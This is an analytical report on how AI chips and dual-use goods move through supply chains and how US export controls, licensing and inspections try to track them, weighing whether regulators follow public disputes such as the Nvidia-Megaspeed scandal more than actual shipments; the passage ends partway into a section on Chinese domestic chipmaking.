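# Tracking the physical supply chains of AI chips and weapons-relevant technology

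## How chips and dual-use goods move, and who checks them

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines, and many other products with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses these exports and investigates breaches. But AI chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, and once a shipment has changed hands a few times, neither the manufacturer nor BIS may know where it is. This has led to debate over whether officials put too much effort into public disputes about which chips to allow and too little into tracking the goods.

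### Licences, lists and ways around them

A dual-use good is an item with both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples. An exporter who wants to sell such a good to a restricted destination applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS screens the parties against its watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each recommend approving the application, denying it or sending it back. BIS can also order an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that a buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. The visit can happen before BIS grants the licence or after the goods ship.

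The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive specified US goods without a licence. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months, during trade negotiations with China, it suspended this change until November 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

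US export controls still apply after goods leave the country. A re-export, which moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another, may need a licence just as the original export did. Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through an intermediate country, and it is often lawful. Diversion means sending a controlled good to a user, place or purpose that the rules forbid. A diverted crate can look the same at the dock as one being lawfully transshipped, because the difference is where it goes next.

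Remote access lets a user rent chips over a network, usually from a cloud company, without taking possession of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that gained access to 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta. US rules barred the sale of those chips to China but not their rental. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

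### From design to scrap

The supply chain for an AI chip begins with its designer. The research group Epoch AI tracks six designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. A designer knows how many of each model it has sold and to which direct customers, but it rarely publishes the figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate Nvidia's and AMD's unit sales from revenue.

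Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for the leading US chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that company leaders identify chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck in building more computing power. A foundry can match every wafer to a customer account, though the account holder may be a front for another buyer. Huawei got around TSMC's weak checks on end customers, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter. After fabrication, a packaging firm joins the processor to its memory in a single module.

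Governments see more at this stage than at most later ones. A BIS rule of January 2025 gave foundries and packaging firms new reporting duties and a standard form for vetting customers. These firms must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways they can do so, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out. These checks concern who ordered the chip, but where it will end up is often still undecided.

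An assembler then mounts the modules in servers, commonly eight to a machine, and logs their serial numbers. If the server leaves from a US port, the exporter normally files an electronic declaration that US officials can search. If it goes from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Japan, customs officials in both places see the papers, but the US government gets no routine declaration.

Goods then pass through distributors and resellers, each with its own invoices. BIS rules require exporters to trace end users down the chain, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks, points to gaps in enforcement among these intermediaries. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, explain why chip companies seldom investigate further. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation.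 BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. Companies therefore have reason to do only enough checking to avoid legal trouble, and US chip firms often do not know where their products end up.

A data-centre operator knows which rack holds each chip and who rents it. A government learns this only through a licence condition, an inspection or an investigation. The licensing rule for Nvidia's H200 chip, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), requires the exporter to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. The buyer must also screen its own customers.

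After a few years the operator may sell the server second-hand. Buyer and seller then hold the only records, unless the sale needs a licence and they apply for one. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to require a notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That requirement wouldn't cover an owner who crushes a dead server on its own premises, because the chips don't cross a border or change owners. A chip destroyed without a record looks the same on paper as a smuggled one, because in both cases the entry remains but the chip is gone.

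### Costly chips, cheap chips and a common unit

AI chips suit this kind of tracking better than most electronics. Few companies make them, and Epoch AI puts their price at tens of thousands of dollars each. Grunewald and Fist cite a reported smuggling order of $120 million for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100s, which works out to $50,000 a chip.

Ordinary microelectronics are traded very differently from AI chips. A microcontroller may cost two dollars, and catalogue distributors worldwide sell the same part for cars, appliances and toys. The flows are still large. Grunewald and Fist cite a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data showing that more than $570 million of US chips went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million a year earlier. If keeping a lifetime record cost five dollars per item, it would add 0.01% to the price of a $50,000 AI chip but more than triple the price of the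 microcontroller.

Because AI chips vary so much in power, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, so a thousand chips that are each two and a half times as powerful count as 2,500. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which Epoch AI tried to capture with a separate index in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also counts the computing power that developers use separately from what they own. A company that rents all its computing power would score zero on ownership. The unit is little help to an inspector looking for a missing chip, because it doesn't identify individual chips as serial numbers do.

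### Four sources of knowledge

Officials and researchers can learn about the flow of goods from paperwork, inspections, signals that devices send, and evidence in markets or recovered equipment.

Paperwork is the broadest check on shipments and the easiest to fake. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises several US prosecutions. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a network allegedly used straw purchasers to obtain chips, relabelled them in US warehouses with an invented brand and classified them as "adapters". The case involved at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports. In another case, the defendants allegedly bought chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor and wrote contracts for fictitious end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Checking that the files were complete might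 not have exposed either scheme.

Even accurate sales records may not show where chips end up. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* noted that Singapore, which has few end users, had come to account for nearly 18 per cent of Nvidia's sales. GAO found that BIS keeps licence information in several classified and unclassified systems and does not give the other reviewing departments ready access to all of it. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes digital waybills, with approved carriers reporting any shipment that fails to arrive on time. This would catch shipments that disappear in transit, but would do less to stop a buyer who accepts delivery and then resells the goods.

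Inspections let officials see the hardware in person. ALX Solutions, a California company at the centre of charges in August 2025, had failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, one of several warning signs in the case. But a visit covers one site on one day, and BIS has few officers to send. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, lists "periodic" on-site audits among the methods that the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who can predict the visit can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the point is sound. Such an owner could also borrow chips to fill the racks for a day.

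Grunewald and Fist propose checking chips without a site visit through location verification, a technical test of whether a chip is in or near its declared place. The software they propose would let an owner prove that a chip is outside China. The test works only on chips that have the software, power and a connection. A chip that doesn't respond may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken or still in its box. A chip in Jakarta would correctly pass the test even if it were rented to a user in Shanghai. To detect such remote use, an investigator needs the operator's access logs, which Morrison Foerster advises cloud companies to consider keeping.

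Online listings, contract awards and recovered equipment provide evidence that nobody in the supply chain meant to provide. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, many with photographs. They call the listed stock figures patchy and probably unreliable, and investigators can seldom trace a listing back to the exporter the chips came from. C4ADS examines Chinese contract awards, including one by Minzu University of China for a facial recognition server. An award is good evidence of what the buyer wanted but weaker evidence of what arrived. Recovered hardware is harder to dispute. Researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military equipment, but the parts came to light only after they had reached the battlefield. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has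 a similar incentive to find evidence, so the absence of detailed cases there is little evidence that chips aren't being smuggled there.

### How the chip rules changed

The current controls date from October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) lists modelling nuclear explosions among the military uses at issue, and says BIS made the rules enforceable before public comment closed to keep buyers from stockpiling. BIS tightened and widened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits and sold it in China.

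In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The first was exempt from licensing, the second was likely to get licences, and the third, which included China, faced a presumption of denial. Industry and several allies objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

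The H20 had an even shorter cycle. BIS began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, and later that year the government let Nvidia resume sales to China, although neither the chip nor anyone's ability to track it had changed. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the sales as necessary to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials.

In January 2026 BIS moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Total shipments there may not exceed half the volume the seller ships to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory confirms what the chips can do but does not check where they go afterwards.

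On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a rule covering remote access to chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s at their rated performance, so INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would far exceed it. The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had judged these countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. In early December, BIS was still licensing H200s for China case by case, while congressional leaders were preparing to use the annual defence bill to bar sales of Nvidia's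 next-generation Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

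## The case that regulators follow public disputes and neglect shipments

According to this argument, regulators neglect shipments because public disputes are easier to see. A new chip rule has a text, a publication date and named opponents, and a bill ends in a vote. A diverted shipment is hidden and technical, and most of the people who know about it work for private firms that would rather not discuss it. An official who spends a month on a rule has something to show the commerce secretary. If she spends the month tracing servers through three resellers, she may find nothing, and nobody would have complained if she hadn't looked. Officials can therefore neglect shipments without being lazy or corrupt, just by answering the questions people ask them.

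AI policy has produced plenty of visible disputes that people could join without knowing where any chip was. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over military use of its AI had two named sides and went to court. The fight over licences for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips set the company against members of Congress who want a harder line on China. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell an advanced chip to China in the same week that Congress released a $900 billion compromise defence bill. The Hill's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* covered the sale alongside the bill's tougher provisions on China.

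### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this method as direct but costly, and list examples: reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies on its behalf, and steps in when they complain.

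Congress has tended to respond to alarms rather than carry out routine oversight, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). It cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who pointed out in the 1980s that routine oversight takes time and effort and earns members little at elections. Responding to an alarm gets members into the headlines.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms is efficient rather than neglectful, because the people affected by an agency's failures can report them more easily than Congress can search for them. But this depends on somebody being hurt and noticing it. A company that is refused a licence knows at once and can call its senator. When a reseller diverts a server, the manufacturer and the reseller have been paid and the buyer has the chips, so nobody in the transaction has a loss to report. Any harm to US security may come years later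 and would be very hard to connect with a single shipment. A Congress that relies on alarms will therefore hear a great deal about licensing and little about diversion, even if the two matter equally.

Some people could still raise the alarm, such as a warehouse worker or a distributor who lost an order to a smuggler. Chip designers are better placed than most, since they know their direct customers. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that his company found diversion hard to control. He testified that it probably came from leakage at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Lawmakers accused him of deliberately ignoring the risks, according to AP's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security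 risks* (2026). Congress would get no warning from Nvidia whether the company can't see that far down the supply chain, as Huang suggests, or chooses not to look, as the lawmakers claim.

McCubbins and Schwartz, however, were writing about Congress, while the charge of neglect is aimed at regulators. BIS's end-use checks are themselves a kind of patrol. Applying the argument to BIS assumes that the agency's priorities follow those of Congress and the White House. That is plausible, because they control its budget and can summon its leaders, but it needs separate evidence.

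Congress may also patrol more than the theory implies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), an exploratory study using new quantitative and qualitative data, suggests that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But the study treats oversight partly as a symbol and a signal to the other branches, so a high count of oversight actions wouldn't show that Congress had asked where shipments went.

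### Why attention comes in bursts

The economist Anthony Downs offered a different explanation, based on how public interest rises and falls. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a bad situation exists but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this point than when the public took notice. A dramatic series of events then causes "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that the government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangements. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the final stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the institutions and programmes created at the peak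 usually survive.

Downs listed three traits of problems that go through this cycle, and chip smuggling shares two of them. The arrangements that cause it benefit a powerful group, since chip companies and resellers earn money on a sale wherever the chip ends up. It is also unexciting, since most of the evidence is invoices and customs forms. The third trait, that a minority of the population suffers directly, as with poverty, fits less well because the risk from smuggling is spread over everyone. No group has a personal reason to keep complaining, so smuggling could stay in the first stage for longer than the problems Downs described.

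*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the US government. It recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. In the five areas where the periods before and after the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Two of the five were defence and international affairs, so the pattern isn't confined to the domestic problems that Downs discussed. A chip-tracking office set up during a burst of interest would therefore have a fair chance of outliving it. However, the study counted organisations, and an office can survive for decades without enough inspectors.

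Downs said little about which events start a burst. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, partly filled this gap by defining a "potential focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, restates his definition. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals possible harm, concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

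A diverted shipment meets few of this test's conditions. The smugglers know about it first, then perhaps an investigator, and the public may hear months or years later when prosecutors unseal a case. A scandal about a famous executive meets more of the conditions, although it has no clear community of victims. The theory therefore predicts that Congress will react more strongly to the scandal than to the diversion.

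But DeLeo and colleagues also give reasons to expect less from a single event. Many disasters increase media coverage without changing policy. Research they cite found that repeated experience of a problem opens the way to new laws, while one-off events tend not to. Evidence that builds up quickly can have much the same effect as a sudden shock. On this account, a run of smuggling prosecutions could lead Congress to act without a scandal.

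### The Nvidia-Megaspeed scandal

Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of whether regulators neglect shipments, because officials were investigating suspected chip smuggling more than a year before the scandal broke. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, reportedly acquired billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, and US officials suspected it of sending some to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a government statement cited in NBC News's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). In May 2025 it requested sales records from Nvidia. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and Commerce investigators inspected the company's facilities with Singaporean law enforcement.

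The next steps are harder to establish. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account based on unnamed officials. According to that account, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior Commerce official. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". If the account is accurate, it suggests another disadvantage of cases hidden from the public, in which the seller may be the only outsider talking to the officials in charge.

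The case became a public matter in November 2026, after revelations that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. President Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was looking into a related matter. Huang resigned within days (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) but was back at the company by 24 November. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on the reaction in Congress that day. House committees interviewed him on 1 December, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

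Senators from both parties asked Jensen Huang about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and the relationship. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, telling her colleagues that the affair was not the main question. She wanted to know how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him. The personal scandal thus got senators to ask about shipments, and without it the hearing on export controls might have drawn a much smaller audience.

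#### What Congress had done before the scandal

Earlier work in Congress changes how the timing looks. In March 2026 federal prosecutors brought several smuggling cases. In one, defendants allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes that scheme and an alleged plot to send 600 restricted chips to China. It also reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had just passed the Chip Security Act, which concerns chip tracking. The committee acted after a series of cases about physical goods, eight months before anyone in Washington was discussing Huang's private life. This fits the idea that evidence can build up until Congress acts.

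The committee also advanced versions of two other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In June more than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to put five AI export-control provisions in the annual defence bill, as FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) describes. By mid-July all three bills were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office. China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan that week, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

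The House's own defence bill is weaker evidence. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's version. In August, American Compass and two other conservative groups wrote to House leaders about the three chip bills, asking that the final law include provisions reportedly already in the Senate amendments. This suggests that the groups weren't relying on the House text to include them, so the House vote is little evidence of whether the House had accepted chip tracking. Semafor reported at the time of the letter that the White House opposed the bills.

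#### What changed afterwards

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the negotiated defence bill, which included all three measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) write in the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the measures had "gained momentum" after the revelations about Huang led lawmakers to examine China's access to US chips.

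The previous year's defence bill gives some idea of what might have happened without the scandal. The version the Senate passed in October 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *"America First" for AI Chips*. The provision would have made chipmakers offer their chips to US companies before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". Congress dropped it from the compromise bill that December, after reported White House resistance (The Hill, 2025). The same White House opposed the 2026 bills, but they got into the compromise text.

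That comparison supports Reuters' account, but it covers only two years, and the scandal wasn't the only thing that changed between them. The GAIN AI Act dealt with who could buy first, so its supporters and opponents differed from those of a tracking requirement. By 2026 the sponsors could also cite new prosecutions and had the support of a House committee. Probably the smuggling cases and months of lobbying got the bills written and through committee, and the scandal then made them harder to remove. DeLeo and colleagues describe something similar after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

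In the executive branch, the Justice Department also set up a task force on AI-related crime in early November, and BIS issued its rule on remote access on November 19, ten days after Trump's remark about the FBI. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing at most, because agencies seldom draft a rule that complex in ten days. The date still looks suspicious because BIS had long advised that such access fell outside its rules.

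The same caution applies to the criminal case. On 8 December prosecutors charged three people with smuggling servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. According to Oreskovic, this was apparently the first time US law enforcement had officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. In those charges, prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. They had charged two of the three people earlier in the year, so their work began before the hearings.

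Defenders of the neglect argument can still point to the defence bill. Besides the three measures, it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. Although the scandal began with a company suspected of diverting chips, only one of the five resulting provisions would help anyone find out where a chip is. The other four would change what companies may sell, rent out or export.

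### How to measure the mismatch

An episode like this can't show how officials usually divide their time. That would require comparing counts of attention and enforcement over the same period. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for chip controls, and existing counts tend to cover only one side. For example, ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* found that measures mentioning China made up a larger share of all legislation in the second half of 2025 than in the first. That is a sign of interest in Congress, but it doesn't show whether BIS inspections rose or fell. Until someone makes the comparison, the mismatch between attention and enforcement is a plausible inference from theory and a few cases.

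The study by DeLeo and colleagues shows how attention could be measured. For each quarter from 1995 to 2020, they counted mentions of several infectious diseases in the Congressional Record, the official account of what members say on the floor, and in New York Times headlines and opening paragraphs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each count rose with the number of human cases. A version for chips would have to separate disputes over what companies may sell from discussion of where the goods went. Someone would need to read the material to do this properly, because a keyword search would treat a senator's question about Huang's relationship and one about Megaspeed's purchases as the same thing.

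A researcher could measure enforcement by counting end-use checks, investigators' hours and new cases. Budgets are a poorer guide to political attention. Peters and Hogwood rejected them because spending can grow through inertia, even when no one has decided that a problem matters more. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own measure, since a government can reorganise an office without changing what its staff do.

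The order of events would reveal more than the totals. If end-use checks rose in the quarters after a burst of news coverage, even though BIS had received no new evidence of diversion, that would suggest the agency was responding to publicity. If checks rose after new intelligence or unusual trade figures, and the coverage came later, the charge of neglect would be much weaker. In the Megaspeed case, the inspection came before the coverage, but that is only one case, and it may be well known partly because investigators had already found something.

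The hardest part is measuring the smuggling itself. DeLeo and colleagues could compare attention with the World Health Organization's case numbers, which doctors and health agencies collect whether or not Congress is interested. There is no similar count for smuggling. Most known cases come from enforcement, so the number of prosecutions in a year depends on how hard officials looked as well as on how much was smuggled. A researcher would need an estimate that didn't depend on what BIS and prosecutors had found, perhaps one built from sales records and market prices.

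Even with good numbers, people could disagree about how much attention shipments deserve. Because a licensing rule applies to every sale of a chip model and an inspection covers a single site, BIS could reasonably spend more hours on rules. This would be neglect only if moving some of those hours to inspections would prevent more harm.

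## The case that export rules matter more than policing

The main argument for spending so much official time on disputes over export rules is that inspections can catch only illegal sales, and many of the chips that Chinese companies use reach them legally. A rule covers every sale of a chip model, while catching a smuggler closes one supply line, perhaps only until someone else reopens it. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a version of this argument at a hearing in January. He said that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the party would probably overtake the United States in AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

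Nvidia's H20 illustrates how much one export rule can let through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US restricted it. That came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, only a third of the report's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. But H100-equivalents measure only calculation speed. The H20 calculated slowly but had fast memory, which helps in running a finished model. Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent for it, compared with $50,000 a chip in the smuggling order that Grunewald and Fist cite, so they evidently valued something that unit doesn't measure.

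Including all of China's other sources changes the comparison. Epoch AI's figures imply that lawful imports and Chinese factories together had supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, nearly twice its median estimate for smuggling. At the upper end of Epoch's range, 1.6 million, smuggling would exceed those other sources combined.

### Licensed H200s

On 19 November 2026 Mast's committee released Commerce Department licensing records. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added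 to it only after getting their licences.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If most of the chips covered in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) were H200s, the approvals would come to roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. If so, BIS approved more computing power in six months than smugglers probably moved in two years.

But few of those chips had arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were negligible even as the number of licensed buyers grew. The first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import approvals that Beijing grants case by case. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance must stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia China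 Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withholds approval for large-scale imports.

If that figure is right, a Chinese rule was holding back far more chips than inspections were. This weakens the claim that the debate in Washington determines what China gets. It also means that Beijing could release a very large number of chips by dropping the rule.

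#### The licensed firm with an empty office

In November several outlets reported that the Trump administration had cleared H200 sales to a Chinese company whose office appeared to be vacant. The story came from three New York Times reporters, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), whose article is cited here in Turkish translation as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. The company, New Matrix, was 17 months old and had its registered address in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. The reporters found a bare grey shell there, with wires hanging in place of light fittings, and the building's directory did not list the company. The Commerce Department had reviewed New Matrix for security risks and given it permission to build H200s into AI computers.

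Later accounts add details that are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* mentions a second approved firm. Mills says the Times used Chinese corporate records to link New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund that the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2024. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a summary of the coverage, notes that the reporting gives no chip count for New Matrix.

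The empty building the reporters found doesn't prove that a shipment is missing, since a young company may register one address and work at another. But a visit before approval would have raised the question of where the company operates, and BIS may have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. For people who think rules matter most, this is a reason to put more effort into licensing. It is also a reason to send more inspectors, since licensing officers in Washington can't see whether an office in Beijing is empty.

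### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Southeast Asia. The New York Times examined trade records for Aivres, a server maker in California, and found that it exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to the region between April 2024 and February 2026. Asia Times recounts that more than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, which ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Aivres also supplied the servers that the Shanghai company INF Tech used in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware.

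At the prices Epoch AI uses for two large smuggling cases, one supplier's $3 billion in exports to Southeast Asia would amount to roughly 170,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly matching China's total H20 imports before the restriction. But the lawful share may be smaller, because Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China, as one of the recipients.

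BIS released its remote-access rule on 15 November. The rule takes effect after 90 days, but companies responded sooner. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that within ten days Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Deutscher (2026), citing CNBC in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, says owners had also put an unusually high number of Nvidia chips up for sale, including thousands of B300s, apparently because they had bought them for data centres with Chinese customers.

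Nvidia's halt is the best evidence that a rule can change where chips go faster than policing can, since an inspection programme that affected four countries in ten days would be hard to design. Still, the halt may be temporary, and somebody will buy the chips that are for sale. Each resale makes a controlled chip harder to trace.

The rule may also have taken little of BIS's own staff time. According to BIS (2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. If so, writing policy does not always use up time that BIS could spend on inspections.

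### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A sale from Nvidia to a company in California isn't an export, even if the company's owners are in China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), an investigation published on 25 November, identified two such buyers, RiCloud AI and Aivres. C4ADS, which studies illicit networks, did the analysis at CBS's request.

RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to Faisal, RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a "preferred" partner with priority access to chips. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings.

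CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college, but that is weak evidence of what RiCloud does with its chips. One of RiCloud's contracts is more informative. This year it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. That company made $609,000 in profit last year, according to Deutscher. At eight chips per server, the lease would cover 2,400 chips, far more than the number at which the November rule requires a licence for Chinese users. The importer may be entering a new business, and the investigation doesn't establish who will use the servers. Kommersant notes that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation.

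Aivres used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, which the United States put on the Entity List in March 2023. The California company then changed its name but kept its offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's summary of the New York Times investigation. Aivres itself is not on the list, and it has Nvidia's highest partner status.

BIS had written a rule for this kind of case, covering firms at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended it during the trade talks with China. A registry of each chip's identity, holder and location could have recorded every Aivres server correctly, but it would not have given officials any power to stop the sales. To stop them, officials would have needed to keep the ownership rule in force and perhaps extend it to purchases made inside the United States.

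### Chipmaking tools

China also makes its own AI chips, and tracking Nvidia's products cannot limit that supply. Mills reports that Chinese designers had 41% of the country's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen to 55%, from about 95% in 2022.

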